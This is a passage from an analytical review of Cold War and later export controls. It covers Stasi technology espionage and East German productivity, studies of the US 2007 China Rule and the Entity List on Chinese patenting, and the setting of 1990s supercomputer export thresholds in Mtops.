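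They calculated from such estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. Equivalently, the American Economic Association says spying kept East German productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15), a gain it puts at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Planners about to invest in an industry might have asked the Stasi for information about it, and the industry would then have grown faster even if the information was useless. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson predicted each sector's reports from informants who were already active in 1970 and so could not have been recruited with later plans in mind. In a separate test, they used the changes that occurred when informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger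 effects, −0.072 and −0.120. They also found that the gap in output per worker narrowed mainly because East German industry grew faster, as one would expect if the stolen information was useful.

The main weakness is that the study has only sixteen industries, and so only sixteen independent histories, however many years each one covers. With a correction for this, a result as strong as the basic estimate would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing if spying had no effect. For each of the two tests that guard against reverse causation, the chance is about 15 percent, which most economists would consider too high to rule out luck. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though it hardly depends on how one measures productivity. The basic estimate stayed between −0.042 and −0.054 in 20 versions with different assumptions about capital.

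### Electronics and the embargo

Relative to output, the Stasi collected more reports on electronics than on any other sector. Electronics, which includes computers and office machines, received 5.3 reports per million euros of output, compared with 3.0 for rubber and plastics, the next highest, and 0.5 for machine building. The keyword "software" appears 9,645 times in the database and "IBM" 2,635 times. A chart from the study, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows East German output of microcomputers rising along with the number of reports on microcomputers and on the American chip makers Intel and Zilog.

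Yet East German electronics did not catch up. Over the period, West German productivity in the sector averaged about eight times East German productivity. It also grew faster, by about 8 percent every three years against 5 percent in the East. If the estimates are right, the gap would have widened even faster without spying. These figures make the Pentagon's claim that the bloc's acquisitions halved the American lead in microelectronics in a decade look doubtful, although an industry with poor average productivity could still have produced a few good chips.

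The electronics sector also accounts for much of the overall result. When Glitz and Meyersson left it out, the estimated effect on output per worker over three years shrank from −0.039 to −0.025, and the effect on total factor productivity over five years shrank from −0.034 to −0.008. Neither smaller estimate is clearly different from zero. The evidence comes largely from the computer industry, which makes it useful for a history of computer controls, but something peculiar to that industry could explain much of the finding.

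The study bears less directly on whether the embargo worked. If East German engineers could have bought the same knowledge or read it in journals, stolen copies would have added little. The returns to spying therefore suggest that useful knowledge was scarce in East Germany, but the embargo was only one possible reason. Western firms also kept secrets from their competitors at home, East Germany was short of Western currency, and Soviet-bloc governments restricted their engineers' travel. Output of polyester fibres and silk also rose with the number of Stasi reports on them, though CoCom's members mostly argued about other goods.

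The 15 percent gain is best read as a rough minimum for how much all these barriers together held East Germany back, since the spies overcame only some of them. Finding the embargo's share would require comparing the gains from stolen information about embargoed goods with the gains from stolen information about similar goods that anyone could buy.

Most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so a control that stopped most leaks could still fail if it missed the important ones. The 20 most productive informants supplied more than a fifth of everything in the database, and one, code-named Froebel, supplied 5,344 pieces between 1982 and 1989. The gains were also larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to West German productivity. That fits the view that a country needs some skill of its own to use foreign technology, which is also how Goodman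 and Hanson explained much of the Soviet lag.

Spying seems to have replaced some East German research. Sectors that received more reports later filed fewer patents relative to their output. In a news story that OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". Macrakis, who has studied the Stasi's technical espionage, says in the same story that this espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany turned to advanced computing and tried to make its own memory chips. If stolen technology discourages research at home, a ban that nobody can evade might encourage it. The Stasi data can't test that, because East Germany was under the embargo throughout.

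### Chinese importers and the 2007 China Rule

A later American rule comes closer to an experiment. On 19 June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the "China Rule", which required a licence for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 groups of products. After public objections, officials reviewed each group's military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold the same products. They dropped 18 groups and kept 59, some of them in electrical machinery, the customs category that includes semiconductors.

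*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported none of those but at least one of the 18 dropped groups. It followed the firms from 2000 to 2013 using customs records, official surveys and patent files.

Their method is called difference-in-differences, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that officials ban exports of one kind of sensor and spare another, and that the firms importing each kind file these numbers of patents a year on average:

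| Importers of | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banned sensor | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| The spared sensor | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +4 |

The first group gained eight patents per firm after the ban, while the second group, which faced no ban, gained four in the same years, perhaps because of a tax break for research. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference, four patents per firm, or 40 percent of the first group's starting level. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have made the same gain without the ban. If the government had also begun to subsidise research on the banned kind of sensor in the year of the ban, the method would wrongly count the resulting patents as an effect of the ban.

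The China Rule cut trade sharply. Compared with the other firms, importers of controlled products became 18 percentage points less likely to buy them from the United States, and the value of those purchases fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of the same products from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so foreign competitors made up only part of the loss. Officials had considered foreign availability when they decided which products to drop from the rule, which makes this result less surprising.

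The fall is much larger than one would expect from a rule about military customers. American exporters, especially small ones, found it hard to tell which Chinese firms had military ties, and many avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble. A programme that let trusted Chinese buyers qualify in advance had such strict conditions that few could meet them.

Relative to the comparison firms, the importers of controlled products then increased their research and development (R&D) spending by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent, and the number of inventors named on those applications by 30.4 percent. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 percent, and those on other subjects by 41.6 percent. The increase in other subjects is larger than one would expect if firms were only trying to replace what they could no longer buy. They may have redesigned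 their products to avoid the missing parts, or something else may have helped them innovate at the same time.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications on related technology rose by 361 percent, with no significant change in other subjects. The percentage is large because they started from only about 0.02 applications per supplier per year. The increase was 0.07 per supplier, or roughly 90 extra applications a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group.

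The dates of the data may also bias the supplier result. Tax records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues used the 2014 relationships for the whole period. A firm that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would appear as a supplier, while one that tried and failed might not. The method could therefore over-represent successful innovators among suppliers, and if the controls created more openings for substitutes, it would exaggerate the rule's effect.

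The main doubt about the results for importers is whether the two groups were alike. Officials chose the 59 products because they mattered more to the military, and the Chinese government may have been promoting the same technologies for the same reason. The study adjusts for conditions in each county and year, and for each firm's earlier growth and research. The two groups also had similar patenting trends before 2007. But none of this would remove the effect of a national programme that started at about the same time and favoured the controlled technologies.

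Liu and colleagues also paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one. The increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method weights the unaffected firms so that their earlier history more closely matches that of the affected firms. It gave estimates of similar size but with less certainty, partly because it could use far fewer firms. The increase in patents related to the controlled products was the most robust result across these checks.

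The affected firms did more research, but over the years studied their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. The study found no significant change in profits or employment. Some of the extra R&D may have gone only to replacing parts that the firms used to buy. The increase in R&D was clearest in private firms. The sample had too few state-owned firms for a reliable estimate, which is a serious gap in the evidence on weapons, since state-owned groups do much of China's military production.

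### Firms on the Entity List

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that American restrictions reduced Chinese firms' patenting. It examined the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies, institutes and people that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The number of Chinese firms on the list rose from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022, with a sharp increase in 2018.

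Cao and colleagues found 182 of the listed Chinese firms in an international patent database. For their main estimate, they compared each firm added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with an unlisted firm in the same industry that had a similar patent record. They counted each invention once, even if a firm had sought patents on it in several countries.

After being put on the list, firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than the comparison group. The fall was 14.0 percent when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. High-technology patents fell most clearly two years after listing. Before listing, the two groups had followed similar trends.

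The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After listing, these firms had fewer American co-inventors and filed fewer patents of every kind. Patenting did not decline at firms without earlier American partners, and by one measure it rose, mainly because more of these firms filed at least one patent in a given year.

Among Chinese firms in general, patenting is more strongly correlated with having American co-inventors than with having European or Asian ones. The loss of American partners is therefore a plausible explanation for the fall, although the correlation may arise because the best Chinese firms attract American partners.

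Listed firms found partial replacements. As a group, they worked more with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. Total patenting fell less at firms with the largest stocks of good patents than at the others, but their international applications fell just as much.

The listing also affected other firms. Chinese companies working in the same technology as a listed firm filed slightly fewer patents, as did companies in fields that built on it. Patenting rose modestly in the fields that supplied ideas to the restricted ones. American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors also filed fewer patents once their own field came under restrictions.

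The hardest problem for this study is that listed firms lost several things at once. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company listed in 2019, lost Google's services for its phones and access to chips from the most advanced manufacturers. A firm that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to patent there, even if its engineers are as inventive as before. Some of the American co-inventors may have worked in the firm's own American laboratories, in which case their disappearance could reflect a closed office more than a broken partnership. Listed firms also had reasons to keep new work secret, which would lower the patent count even if they invented just as much.

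### Losing goods and losing colleagues

The two Chinese studies need not contradict each other. When a ban stops a firm from buying a component, the firm has more reason to develop one, and its domestic suppliers can expect customers. A firm that loses experienced colleagues to a ban on collaboration may have just as much reason to invent but finds it harder. If this explanation is right, the effect on patents depends on whether the added incentive outweighs the lost productivity.

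Some of Cao and colleagues' results support this. Patenting held steady or rose among listed firms that had no American partners to lose. The rise in patenting in fields that supply restricted technologies also resembles the response of Chinese suppliers to the China Rule. The Bucy task force had similarly distinguished know-how from finished products.

But the studies differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the opposite results:

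| | China Rule (Liu and colleagues) | Entity List (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the restriction | Type of product and military use | Name of the buyer |
| Years in which firms came under it | 2007 | 2013–2019 |
| Typical affected firm | Importer with little or no patenting | Heavy patenter, often selling abroad |
| What the firm lost | One or more imported products | American goods and technology, and often partners and markets |
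| Patents counted | Chinese applications, including minor "utility" patents | Inventions filed anywhere, excluding utility patents |
| Change in patents | +41.3 percent | −9.9 percent |

The severity of the restriction may matter as much as its type. A firm that loses one component can still buy the rest and have its engineers work on a replacement. Huawei had to replace an operating system and find new sources of advanced chips at the same time. Firm size may also matter, since a first patent is a large percentage increase for a small importer, and a company with hundreds of patents can hardly match that rate. To properly separate the effect of losing goods from that of losing collaborators, one would need to compare similar firms in the same years, some of which lost only goods and others only collaborators.

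*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) gives some further evidence that ideas travelled less freely. It compares whole technology fields that American policy restricted with fields that it did not. In the restricted fields, applications by Americans for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 percent, depending on the statistical model. Applications in China by Chinese inventors and by other foreigners did not fall significantly.

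The drop in patent filings in China does not necessarily mean that knowledge was lost, because patents are public and a Chinese engineer can read an American one whether or not its owner also files in China. Companies file there chiefly to protect their sales, so the drop may mostly reflect the business they expected to lose. The study also suggests that Chinese companies that depended on the American market filed less abroad because that market had shrunk for them. If so, some of the decline that Cao and colleagues found could be due to falling sales rather than the loss of collaborators.

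### What patents leave out

Economists like to use patents because governments record them for every firm and year, but patents are a poor guide to whether a rival has caught up. A Chinese factory that learned to make an exact equivalent of a banned American sensor would have defeated the control, but it could not properly patent the copy because patents are supposed to protect something new. Another firm might file twenty patents on small improvements to a sensor that still did not work well enough for a missile. Military laboratories also have good reason not to publish their best work.

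Patents can be a misleading measure of how well an industry is doing. Between 1970 and 1989, East Germany's electronics industry filed more patents per unit of output than West Germany's, but its productivity was about an eighth as high. Low output inflates the East German ratio, but the patent figures alone would still have suggested that the industry was doing well.

The Chinese patent total in Liu and colleagues' study also needs care because it includes utility patents, which cover lesser inventions. They therefore checked invention patents that the Chinese patent office later approved, and these also increased after 2007. The office should reject anything already known abroad, so the increase is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show whether the new inventions were as good as the banned imports. Cao and colleagues used citations, which come closer to measuring importance,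 but an idea can be widely cited long before anyone can manufacture it.

R&D spending is even harder to interpret, because it measures firms' effort rather than their results. Suppose a firm used to import a component for $1 million a year and now spends $3 million a year trying to make it. The increase would appear in the statistics as a stronger commitment to innovation, and in the early years the data would look the same whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. If it fails, the control has both delayed the firm and cost it money. If it succeeds, the exporting country has lost a customer and may have gained a competitor.

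*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines how far Chinese inventions depend on American science. Earlier studies usually covered only the Chinese patents that firms also filed in the United States, about 1 percent of the total. This one compares the wording of 6.4 million Chinese patents with that of 38 million scientific papers, and records which countries' papers use the same scientific phrases. As the title indicates, China has come to rely more on its own science. If that is right, cutting off American collaborators should do less damage now than it did to the firms that Cao and colleagues studied. But Chinese science was growing fast anyway, so the trend alone isn't proof that the restrictions caused it. Shared phrases also reveal little about the practical skills that engineers pass on when they work together.

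*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy dates from August 2022 to December 2024. It compares how often people copied AI projects to work on them with how often they copied other software. Copying a project is closer to actual use than filing a patent is. However, the study has to guess each user's region from the time of day, and the number of copies doesn't measure how well a program performs.

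Of these studies, only Glitz and Meyersson's makes productivity its main outcome, and productivity is an average over a whole industry. That average could stay low even if a single favoured laboratory built an excellent computer. A more direct test of the China Rule would compare the dates when Chinese factories could first make each of the 59 controlled products to the American standard with the dates for the 18 products that officials dropped. Import records can't provide these dates, because imports fall both when a domestic product replaces a foreign one and when buyers have to do without.

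## Engineering studies of where to set the supercomputer threshold

The engineers who studied the American supercomputer rules in the 1990s tried to work out which computers a government could still keep from a determined buyer, and whether the armed forces needed such computers for anything important. They could do this largely from sales figures and technical specifications. Their task was narrower than that of economists, who have had to infer from patents and imports what a country learned to make when it was denied exports.

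### From a list of names to a number

The United States made nearly all the world's largest computers until Japanese firms began to compete in the early 1980s. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that this arrangement also covered sales to non-communist countries, while CoCom's controls did not.

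For seven years the arrangement applied to about ten computers, which officials listed by name. They added a new model if it could do more than 100 million floating-point operations a second. Scientists mostly use floating-point arithmetic because it can handle very large and very small numbers in the same calculation. The US government did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to suspect that their Japanese competitors were treated more leniently.

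Congress demanded a public definition of a supercomputer in 1988. The Commerce Department first proposed 160 million operations a second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, and later suggested three limits for different groups of countries. In June 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 Mtops. Buyers of computers above the threshold had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded the computer's use. The safeguards were light for Britain and France and heavier elsewhere, and officials generally refused sales to countries such as Iran.

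The limit was out of date within two years. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker. An employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers, now exceeded it. The administration proposed 2,000 Mtops that September. Japan would agree only to 1,500, and that limit took effect in February 1994.

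A year later the government began another review. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a roughly three-month study by Seymour Goodman, who had written the 1979 account of Soviet computing, and two colleagues. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tried to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that anyone could repeat.

### Three premises and a gap

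Goodman and colleagues argued that supercomputer controls make sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a supercomputer, and without one people cannot solve them or can solve them only badly.
2. Some hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to work on these problems. A computer that can help to design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot build one.
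3. Supercomputers have features that let governments control who gets them.

They thought all three had held during the Cold War, and knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. As with other smuggling, the number of undetected cases is unknown. But a supercomputer was harder to hide than a VAX because it needed its own cooling system and regular visits from the maker's engineers.

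To test the premises in 1995, Goodman and colleagues turned the third into a lower bound and the first into an upper bound. The lower bound of controllability, *L*, is the performance below which machines are too small, common or easily combined for anyone to stop their spread. The upper bound, *A*, is the performance that the least demanding important military task above *L* requires. A threshold *T* is then defensible if

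L ≤ T < A

If *T* is below *L*, exporters need licences to sell machines that a hostile buyer can get anyway. If *T* is above *A*, exporters can sell a computer without a licence even though the buyer needs it and could not otherwise obtain it. There is no reason for the policy if no important task needs more than *L*. The policy also fails if the fastest computers in the world are hardly better than *L*, because little is left to control.

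The formula does not include the second premise. Goodman and colleagues thought public information was enough to show that several countries met it, but they left it mainly to intelligence and foreign policy officials to assess.

### What officials could no longer track

"Uncontrollable" has no exact meaning, since almost any machine can be controlled if a government will pay enough to track it. Goodman and colleagues looked for features that make tracking expensive. Small machines are easy to move and need no special room. Old machines are hard to track because their first owners sell them, and the manufacturer no longer knows where they are. One supercomputer maker said customers removed half of its systems within four years.

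The number of computers sold also affects how easily a manufacturer can keep track of them. A firm can easily track a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and manufacturers put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from about 200 to several thousand. Tracking also depends on how the computers are sold. Cray sold directly to its customers, but most workstation companies sold through dealers and firms that built the machines into larger systems, so no single company followed a computer from the factory to its user.

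Scalability, the ease with which an owner can add processors, caused the most trouble for a rule based on speed. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a PowerChallenge server with two processors and $1.2 million for one with eighteen. A buyer could import a small version under the limit, then add processor boards without the manufacturer's help, so the manufacturer might know where the machine was but not how fast it had become.

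By these tests, the most powerful uncontrollable machines of mid-1995 were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400. Both were servers whose processors, up to 36 in the Challenge and 64 in the CS6400, shared one memory. Customers had already installed several thousand Challenge cabinets.

A new model can be controlled until enough units have spread and a second-hand market has developed. Goodman and colleagues assumed this would take two years. On that assumption, the lower bound was about 4,200 Mtops in 1995 and would reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They rounded the 1995 figure to a range of 4,000–5,000 and expected the bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

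The result depends heavily on the two-year allowance, which is a judgment. Workstation makers often got 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so Goodman and colleagues admitted that one year might be more realistic for some machines. In that case, any threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would already be going out of date in 1996.

Goodman and colleagues also left out clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network. Nobody could control a cluster, since its parts were on general sale and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. But many programs ran badly on clusters, so Goodman and colleagues based the bound on the shared-memory servers. This made the bound too low for any task that a cluster could do well.

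The computers that Russia, China and India built for themselves did not raise the bound, because by 1995 most were slower than the best American servers whose export could not be controlled.

### What the armed forces needed

To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked scientists and engineers for the least powerful computer that would do their job. The question was unfamiliar because people who run large calculations nearly always want a faster machine, and when they get one they make the problem bigger. The Defense Department's database of about 700 applications recorded what its laboratories had and hoped to buy, rather than what they needed. The researchers had time to interview only a small fraction of the users.

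Once somebody has done a task, the minimum computing power it requires does not rise, and better methods usually reduce it. The lower bound rises as the computers available to everyone improve, so it eventually exceeds each task's requirement. For example, McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a Defense Department advisory board's report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray rated at 958 Mtops, less than a quarter of the lower bound in 1995.

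Most of the other work could also be done on computers that export controls could not keep from foreign buyers. A large share of the research and design applications needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Officials had traditionally justified supercomputer controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, but Goodman and colleagues concluded that uncontrollable machines could now handle essentially all the basic tasks in both fields. A country could use them to design a first nuclear weapon. More powerful machines might still help it develop a second generation of weapons or check its existing ones, especially if it had data from earlier tests.

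The tasks that still needed fast computers were increasingly part of military operations, where a late answer is useless. A workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a global weather model with grid points 120 kilometres apart, but a forecast for military operations needed points 45 kilometres apart, which took more than 10,000 Mtops. Computers aboard aircraft and ships also had to be small, use little power and withstand vibration, which ruled out a room full of linked workstations.

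Computing requirements clustered at two levels. One group of tasks, starting at about 7,000 Mtops, included developing acoustic sensors, making images from radar signals and searching for targets by infrared from a ship. The other, starting at about 10,000 Mtops, included military weather forecasting, data processing on unmanned aircraft, and nuclear explosion simulations by countries with test data.

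These figures describe how Americans did the work. A Russian or Chinese programmer with a less powerful computer has more reason to find an efficient method, so the same job might need less computing power in those countries. Goodman and colleagues knew of this objection but had no good way to measure the difference. GAO later criticised the study, and Goodman's reply is in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

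### How long the gap would last

With a lower bound of 4,000–5,000 Mtops and important tasks from about 7,000, the government had a gap in which to put a threshold. Goodman and colleagues compared four ranges:

| Threshold (Mtops) | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls everything that governments can control, but goes out of date quickly in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few further tasks and should last through 1996 |
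| 7,000–10,000 | Gives up the sensor and radar tasks for little commercial gain |
| 10,000–15,000 | Gives up weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and nuclear simulation too early |

Their figures also show how soon each group of tasks would escape control. A rise in the lower bound from 4,200 in 1995 to 7,600 in 1997 means that it doubles about every 28 months. A task that needs *A* Mtops then stays out of reach for this long after mid-1995:

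months = 28 × log₂(A ÷ 4,200)

Computers rated at 7,000 Mtops would remain controllable for about 21 months, until early 1997. Those rated at 10,000 would remain so for about 35 months, until the spring of 1998, and those at 15,000 for about 51 months, until the autumn of 1999. Goodman and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they guessed that most national security applications would be possible on uncontrollable machines before the end of the decade. More demanding tasks would appear in the meantime, such as a radar system planned for one unmanned aircraft, which would need about 80,000 Mtops. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

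The government announced new rules in October 1995 and put them into effect in January 1996. These sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, western Europe, Japan, Australia and others | At no level |
| 2 | South America, South Africa, much of South-East Asia and others | Above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others | Above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
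| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Always, and officials expected to refuse |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 was at the top of the range Goodman and colleagues favoured. The military limit was less than half their lower bound, so on their reasoning a weapons laboratory could get a faster computer without much difficulty. A low limit could still be useful if it made sellers and officials investigate the customer, a purpose the study accepted.

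Three years later, the same method led to a more pessimistic conclusion. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". There were still plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without a computer that governments could withhold.

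According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the 1998 study, faster microprocessors had made powerful machines smaller and cheaper. Better connections between processors let more companies build them, and buyers could order new and used systems by post. Whether a computer could be controlled now depended partly on whether its owner needed the manufacturer's help to run it. Georgia Tech's list of publications describes the study as much of the basis for the looser limits of 1999.

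The announcement also called the earlier forecast correct, because machines above 2,000 Mtops had become widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, since the 1995 study had already put the lower bound at more than twice that level and forecast about 7,500 Mtops for 1997.

### How quickly the limits went out of date

McLoughlin and Fergusson record the limits that followed. The table lists the Tier 3 limits from 1996 on, each with an ordinary machine that exceeded it.

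| Date | Limit (Mtops) | An ordinary machine above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Silicon Graphics workstations, by February 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Shared-memory servers first shipped in about 1993 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Shared-memory servers first shipped in about 1995 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Servers first shipped by about 1997, if the 1995 forecast was right |
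| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | Four-processor Itanium server (about 24,000) |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor Itanium server (about 48,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Sixteen-processor Itanium server (about 95,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A 32-processor Itanium server matched it exactly |

The 1995 study allowed two years between a server's first shipment and its use in setting the lower bound, so a server that set the bound in 1995 must have first shipped in about 1993, and one that set it in 1997 in about 1995. The server dates for the limits of 1994, 1996 and 1999 are based on this allowance. The scores of the smaller Itanium servers are estimates. One Itanium, an Intel chip for large servers, scored 6,500 Mtops and a server with 32 of them scored 190,000, so each extra processor added about 5,900. Other machines may have passed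 the limits of 2000 and 2001 before the Itanium did.

On this evidence, the 195 limit lasted at most 20 months. The 1994 and 1996 limits were already below the performance of the largest servers on sale when they took effect, though those servers could cost more than a million dollars and were hardly ordinary. If we allow two years for the market to mature, the 1,500 limit lasted until about 1995 and the civilian limit of 7,000 until about 1997.

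Between June 1991 and January 2002 the limit rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of 974. On average, it doubled about every 13 months.

This average measures how fast officials raised the limit, which differed from the rate at which computers improved. The limit did not rise steadily. It doubled about every 11 months until January 1996. The civilian limit for Tier 3 then stayed at 7,000 until July 1999, when it rose to 12,300, less than double after 42 months. From then until January 2002, it doubled every seven or eight months. The annual reviews that Goodman and colleagues recommended would have produced smaller and more frequent increases.

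The tiers also make the series imperfect, because the 195 limit applied in some form to nearly every country except Japan, while the 190,000 limit applied only to Tier 3. Buyers in western Europe had faced no limit since 1996. The limit for Brazil effectively disappeared in January 2001, when President Clinton merged the first two tiers. The limit for military buyers in China rose only from 1,500 to 6,500 between early 1994 and July 1999, doubling every 31 months.

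Government procedures added to the delays. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, exporters had to notify the government before shipping computers above 2,000 Mtops to Tier 3. The president could raise that level, but only six months after justifying the change to Congress. If the right limit doubles every 13 months, it rises by about 38 percent in those six months. International agreements could take longer to put into effect. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on changes to their computer controls in December 2000, but the Bureau of Export Administration did not issue the American rule implementing them until March 2002.

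The 1995 forecast that the lower bound would pass 16,000 before 2000 looks fairly accurate when compared with the actual limits. The highest Tier 3 limit officials had announced by the end of 1999 was 12,300, and they raised it to 20,000 in February 2000. After that, the limits rose much faster than the lower bound's earlier trend. If the lower bound had kept doubling every 28 months from 16,000 at the start of 2000, it would have been about 29,000 in January 2002, when the actual limit was more than six times as high.

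Machines may have improved faster than Goodman and colleagues expected, but officials had also changed how they set the limit. The 1995 method would have kept a new server under control for about two years. The January 2002 limit was just high enough to let exporters sell the popular 32-processor Itanium server without a licence, and the trade press reported that the chip's arrival prompted the change. Because officials now set the limit to fit manufacturers' plans, its rise after 2000 is weak evidence of what a hostile buyer could already obtain.

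By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. These cheap machines had reached the levels at which the 1995 study had found its main groups of military tasks. They could not necessarily do those tasks, because the score did not measure several things the tasks required.

### A Macintosh and a games console

Apple's Power Mac G4 was one of two consumer products that came under the rules in this period. It went on sale in the autumn of 1999, and the faster versions scored above 2,000 Mtops, the level at which exporters had to notify the government of sales to Tier 3 countries. President Clinton had told Congress in July that he would raise the level to 6,500, but the six-month wait had not ended. Apple used the restriction in its advertising and called the G4 a supercomputer. The restriction on the G4 ended early in 2000.

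In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry required permission for large shipments of Sony's PlayStation 2, on the grounds that its fast image processing might help guide missiles. But anyone could buy one in a Tokyo shop and carry it abroad. By the tests in *Building on the Basics*, the console was about as uncontrollable as a computer could be, because it was small, cheap and sold in enormous numbers.

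### What the score left out

The Mtops figures came from the Composite Theoretical Performance formula, which the Commerce Department published in February 1992. For a single arithmetic unit, the part of a processor that adds and multiplies, it is short:

TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

A unit's score in Mtops is *R* × (1/3 + *W*/96), where *R* is the number of operations it can do, in millions per second, and *W* is the number of bits in each number it works on. A unit that does 200 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers scores 200 × (1/3 + 2/3) = 200 Mtops, just above the 1991 limit. At the same speed on 32-bit numbers, it scores only 133.

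A computer with several units gets the sum of their scores after a discount:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

The formula counted the fastest unit in full. In the version in force by the mid-1990s, *C* was 0.75 for every other unit that shared the same memory. In Goodman and colleagues' figures for the Cray C90, one processor scored 1,437 Mtops, eight scored 10,625 and sixteen scored 21,125. Each additional processor added about 1,312 Mtops, so the formula rated sixteen processors at nearly fifteen times one processor, whatever program they ran.

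Real programs differ widely in how well they use many processors. The 1995 study describes an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on 16 IBM workstations joined by an ordinary office network. The workstations were rated at an estimated 40 Mtops each, or 640 in total, but they took four times as long as a single Cray processor rated at 500, because the parts of a weather model constantly exchange data and the network was slow. Their combined rating therefore overstated their speed on this model, relative to the Cray, by a factor of about five. Even with a network 100 times faster, they would have run at only about half the Cray's speed.

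A slow network slows other work much less. A program that draws an image by tracing rays of light can give each part of the picture to a different machine and combine the results at the end. A cluster of cheap workstations could match a supercomputer on such problems. The rules offered no way to calculate a CTP for a cluster, and no single figure would have been right for both kinds of work.

The formula also ignored memory. NASA tried a set of standard test programs on its Silicon Graphics workstations and found that slightly more than half of the programs were too big to run on any of them. The formula also left out size, reliability and the ability to deliver an answer by a fixed time, which mattered a great deal for a computer in an aircraft. Some military systems hardly depended on speed. During the 1991 Gulf War, most of the American communications network ran on workstations rated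 at about 21 and 53 Mtops. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but worked efficiently by February 1991, entirely because of better software.

Goodman and colleagues nevertheless thought CTP did about as well as one simple number could. Its designers wanted a score that officials could calculate for any kind of computer from its hardware alone, without running a program. The 1995 study proposed that officials instead start from a list of important military tasks and remove each task once people could do it at similar cost on computers whose export could not be controlled. Officials would then consider memory, connections and physical size as well as speed.

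The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, was still a single number. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the other Wassenaar members accepted it that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to American rules the following April.

Its weights, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, widen the gap between true supercomputers and machines made from ordinary chips. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, had a peak rate about three and a half times that of the 2006 server processor described earlier, but its weighted score is about ten times as high. The 0.9 reflects the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on programs of interest to the government.

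The metric largely excludes consumer products. A processor that cannot work on 64-bit numbers scores zero, which would have exempted the PlayStation 2's 32-bit graphics hardware. The multimedia functions in mass-market chips, which do a few operations at a time on short rows of numbers, do not count as vector processing.

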